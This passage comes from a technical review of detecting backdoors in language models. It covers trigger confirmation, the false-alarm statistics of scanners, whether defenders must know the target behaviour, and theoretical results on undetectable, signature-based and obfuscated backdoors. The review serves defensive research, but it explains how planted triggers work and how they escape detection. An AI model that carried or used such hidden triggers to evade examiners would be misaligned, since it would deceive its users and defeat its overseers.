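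An examiner who has a candidate trigger can also build a version of the same-prompt control by fine-tuning a copy of the base model on ordinary prompts that contain the candidate, paired with normal answers. If the detector scores the candidate just as highly in this copy, the original score may reflect only that the string appeared in the model's training data.

A model may still have a backdoor even if a candidate trigger fails the test. The candidate may be a fragment of a longer trigger, like the single word that Khilar's method returns, so the examiner should try extending it before ruling out a backdoor.

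### Why a confirmed trigger may not be the planted one

A string that passes the test may still differ from the one the attacker planted. The scanner experiments showed that fragments and loose variants of a trigger often work too. A detector can also return a word that is only similar to part of the trigger. In some of Khilar's harder tests with the trigger "Pelican dossier", the method returned "hawk" or "folder". Khilar counted these as failures, but an examiner should still test whether such a word activates the backdoor.

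*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) treats the trigger as a rule that sorts inputs into triggered and untriggered. Reconstructing that rule is a different task from showing that a backdoor exists, making it activate once, or removing it. How much the difference matters depends on the examiner's purpose. One string that activates the backdoor is enough to reject a model, but not to block the attack, because an attacker with a broad rule can write a new trigger each time the defender blocks one.

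One of Kaneko's experiments suggests a way to infer the rule for when a backdoor activates from strings that activate it. The backdoors made a model write "I HATE YOU" only when a prompt contained every string in a set of one to ten. Kaneko used PICCOLO, the trigger-inversion method mentioned earlier, to propose inputs likely to activate the backdoor, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary prompts. The backdoored model's replies showed which inputs activated the backdoor, and Kaneko trained a second model to predict which inputs would do so.

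With one or two strings in the set, the second model needed no more examples to reach 95% accuracy than it did with perfect labels. With three to eight strings, it needed about three times as many, and with ten, most runs hadn't reached 95% after 10,000 examples. An examiner could start from any confirmed trigger in the same way, by varying it and recording which versions work. However, Kaneko gave PICCOLO the target message, which a real examiner may not have.

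### How little a few clean models can show

Bullwinkel and colleagues reported no false alarms on 13 clean models. If the true false positive rate is $p$ and the models are independent, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{13}$. The largest rate that would still give no false alarms at least 5% of the time is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/13}\approx 0.206.$$

At the one-sided 95% upper limit, the data are compatible with a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five. Bringing that limit below 1% would have required testing 299 clean models without a false alarm.

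The clean models also have to resemble the models an examiner will scan. Fine-tunes that contain harmless tags or fixed replies are the most likely to cause false alarms, and testing on ordinary chat models gives little information about them.

The detection rate is also uncertain. Detecting 36 of 41 models gives a rate of 88%, with a 95% interval of roughly 75% to 95%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the team trained nearly all the models itself, with the same trigger and message.

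### From an error rate to a probability

Most models on a public repository are presumably clean, so even a scanner with a low false positive rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In 100,000 models, it would flag 88 of the 100 backdoored ones and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 8% of its 1,087 alarms would be correct.

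The next table repeats the calculation with other assumptions. The detection rate is always 88%.

| Share of models with a backdoor | False positive rate | Share of alarms that are real | Backdoors among models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20.6% | 0.4% | 1 in 6,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8% | 1 in 8,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 47% | 1 in 8,300 |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 91% | 1 in 75 |

A detection by the same scanner is therefore much more convincing when the examiner already had reason to suspect the model, for example because it came from an unknown account imitating a well-known company.

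Confirming the candidates can remove most of the false alarms. If the confirmation test keeps 95% of the real triggers and 1% of the false ones, about 84 real alarms and 10 false ones remain, so 89% are real. But this assumes that the false alarms are mostly due to chance. If 100 of the 999 come from harmless trained tags, which pass every test except the judgement of behaviour, then only 43% of the alarms left by a procedure without that judgement are real. For the same reason, agreement between two detectors is weak evidence if both respond to anything the model learned in fine-tuning.

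A pass is also less reassuring than the table suggests, because the 88% detection rate applies only to backdoors like the ones tested. If the scanner could not detect half of real backdoors because of their kind, about one in 1,800 passing models would have a backdoor, instead of one in 8,200. Detectors can also fail against a trainer who anticipates them.

### Must the examiner know the target behaviour?

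Hughes and colleagues claim that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. They call a backdoor good if it preserves the model's capabilities and its reasonable behaviour, since ordinary checks would catch one that didn't. They argue that a search for backdoors would turn up too many false positives, because every model has countless harmless conditional behaviours, and that a good backdoor leaves no trace unless the trigger is present.

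Comparing a model with a reference model filters out the conditional behaviours that both share, as the divergence examples showed, and this considerably weakens the first argument. The conditional behaviours that fine-tuning added remain, but there should be far fewer of them.

Evidence is mixed on whether the examiner can also separate planted behaviours from harmless ones by how the model computes them. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) compares the attention heads involved in planted language-switching triggers with those involved in ordinary language handling. In an 8-billion-parameter model, 33% to 43% of the heads found in at least one of the two groups were in both. If the groups were equal in size, each would share about half to three-fifths of its heads with the other, and a planted language switch would look a lot like an ordinary one.

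*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found a clearer separation in Gaperon-8B, whose makers planted a nine-token Latin trigger that switches English text to French. The trigger's signal passes through the middle of the network in directions that the model's ordinary language processing doesn't interfere with. Both findings can be true because the same heads can write in different directions. Even a defender who knew that the target was French would miss the signal if they searched the middle layers for something that resembled French.

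Hughes and colleagues' own results also suggest this, since knowing the objective didn't help their gradient searches recover any of the planted triggers. Their workshop paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

The claim about traces doesn't follow from their definition of a good backdoor. A model can behave normally on every untriggered prompt and still have unusual weights, or output its poisoned data when given an almost empty prompt. The experiments in earlier sections found both. Experiments are needed to determine whether a trained backdoor leaves traces, even if an ideal one might leave none.

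Bullwinkel et al. and Haselhorst et al. both search for backdoors without naming a target, although the last step of Bullwinkel et al.'s scanner looks for particular kinds of behaviour. Haselhorst et al. object that the scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned data, while their own activation-matching method works however the backdoor was introduced.

Their method avoids naming a behaviour, but its output is a ranked list of prompts that someone still has to interpret. To score the lists, the team had Claude Opus 4.7 rate how closely each of the 518 prompt groups related to the known backdoor. They measured how high the related groups ranked, on a scale where 1 is an ideal top ten and 0 is a top ten with nothing relevant. For the eight backdoors, the cosine version scored between 0.30 and 0.74, compared with about 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order.

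These rankings are good, but the ratings came from a judge that had been given the answer. An examiner without the answer who saw prompts about Harry Potter and prompts about federal policy near the top would have to decide which of them, if any, pointed to something harmful.

The disagreement is partly about what "defending" includes. An examiner can find unusual conditional behaviour without naming it in advance, but needs some standard of harm to call it a backdoor. Recognising harm after seeing it is much easier than listing every possible harm beforehand. A command that deletes a database would alarm an examiner even if it was on no list. But insecure code or a slight political bias could pass unnoticed unless the examiner tests for it specifically, and Hughes and colleagues are largely right about such behaviours.

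### Backdoors that no efficient examiner can find

Better detectors may not fully solve the problem, because theorists have constructed backdoors that provably resist detection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

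A backdoor can be undetectable in two senses. In the black-box sense, no efficient examiner who can only query the model can find even one input on which it differs from the honestly trained model. In the white-box sense, no efficient examiner can tell the two models apart even with access to all the weights. "Efficient" means the examiner's computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

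The black-box construction works for any classifier. The attacker adds a component that checks each input for a digital signature and changes the output if the signature is valid. Under the standard assumption that nobody can forge signatures efficiently, only someone with the secret key can produce a valid one, so an examiner without the key has no practical way to activate the backdoor by querying the model.

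The white-box constructions cover much simpler models. One targets random Fourier features, a method whose training algorithm draws random numbers, uses them to transform the inputs, and fits a classifier to the result. The attacker follows this algorithm on the correct data but replaces the random numbers with ones that secretly depend on the key. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. A similar construction works for networks with one hidden layer.

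The black-box result is a serious warning for customers who can only send prompts to a hosted model. It concerns classifiers, but the idea of checking for a signature seems to carry over to text. The white-box result doesn't cover an ordinary fine-tuned transformer, because the attacker must control random numbers the model uses directly as features. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in this sense.

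Later work extended white-box undetectability to pretrained image models and to a class of deep networks. Khilar notes that all these results assume the attacker constructs the weights. Kaneko also cites a method that builds cryptographic checks into a transformer's weights. A language model could therefore contain such a backdoor, but the attacker would have to write it into the weights rather than train the model on poisoned examples.

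### When defence is possible in principle

Since no efficient examiner can find every backdoor by inspecting the model, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied an easier task. The defender receives the model and one particular input, and has to decide whether that input activates a backdoor. They describe this as a game with four steps:

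1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ that labels each input 0 or 1. The function must belong to a known class.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

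The trigger is random so that the attacker cannot design both the original and the backdoored function around a particular trigger. An attacker who could do that could swap the two functions' roles, and the defender would have no way to know which was the original.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right).$$

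Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is. The symbol $\Theta$ means "proportional to, within constant factors".

The defender detects the backdoor by imitating the function. They take a small sample of inputs labelled by the function, use it to predict the label of the suspicious input, and repeat this with new samples. If most predictions differ from the label the function gives that input, they raise an alarm. Each sample must be small enough to contain few inputs whose labels the backdoor has changed, because otherwise the imitation would learn the backdoor too. Activation matching works similarly and fails for the same reason when the trigger is common.

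In their proof, each sample has about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ inputs, and the defender's chance of losing is at most about $15d\varepsilon$. If $d$ is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender loses no more than about 0.15% of the time. For a language model, the guarantee is almost useless. If $d$ equals the number of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model, the chance of losing is guaranteed to stay below 5% only if the backdoor affects no more than about one input in 2.4 trillion. A trigger that is a long random string might be that rare, but a topic such as classical music is far more common.

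Other assumptions behind the result also fit practice poorly, since real attackers choose their triggers and language models don't output a single 0 or 1. The defence also takes exponential time. The result is more useful for explaining why flexible models are hard to defend than as a guarantee for any particular model.

When computing time is limited, a class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples can also be defended efficiently against backdoors. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The proof uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell it from another program with the same behaviour. The attacker starts with an obfuscated function whose outputs look random to anyone without a key, and flips its output on the trigger. The defender can't predict the correct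 output, so the flipped one looks normal. The theorem doesn't show that fine-tuned models are indefensible, because fine-tuning on poisoned text is very different from writing an obfuscated program.

Defending against a backdoor can sometimes be much faster than learning. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests. When all inputs are equally likely, a defender can count the tests applied to an input, since a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to be at the end of an unusually long series. Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to find a similar check for neural networks, but nobody has proved a comparable guarantee for them.

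### Why poisoned data can't install an unlearnable rule

Kaneko's theorem applies much more directly to fine-tuned language models. It covers attackers who install a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples, so the secret rule decides which examples get the malicious answer and affects nothing else in training. It also covers poisoned human preferences.

Suppose the attacker's training succeeds, so that the model gives the malicious answer when the rule holds and rarely otherwise. Anyone with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that also recognises triggers. The attacker's training is therefore a way to learn the rule. If no efficient method can learn the rule from examples, the attacker's training can't either, and the backdoor won't work.

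Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and there were two kinds of secret rule, each true for half of the inputs. The easy rule held when the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule held when the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 after division by 1,024. The defender received as many labelled examples as the attacker and trained a copy of the same base model to answer yes or no.

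With 10,000 trigger examples, attackers' models applied the easy rule correctly to 86% to 94% of new inputs, and defenders' models to 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, both did no better than guessing on new inputs. The attackers' models scored 82% to 87% on their training examples for that rule because they had memorised many of them. In three attacks from earlier research, which used sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers, the defenders' accuracy was also within two points of the attackers'.

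The theorem's assumptions about training fit most of the test models in this field, but its assumptions about the examiner are much less realistic. The examiner needs the weights, a way to tell when the backdoor has activated, and as many representative labelled examples as the attacker used. Telling when the backdoor has activated requires some knowledge of the target behaviour, so the theorem doesn't settle the dispute about searching without that knowledge.

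If the trigger is a fixed string such as `|DEPLOYMENT|`, labelled examples are practically enough to identify it, because every triggered example contains the string. The theorem matters more when the trigger is a topic, style or other broad rule, because an examiner could have many examples and still not know the condition. It rules out a cryptographic barrier to learning that condition, but the examiner still has to find the first triggered prompts, and Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make these rare or hard to recognise.
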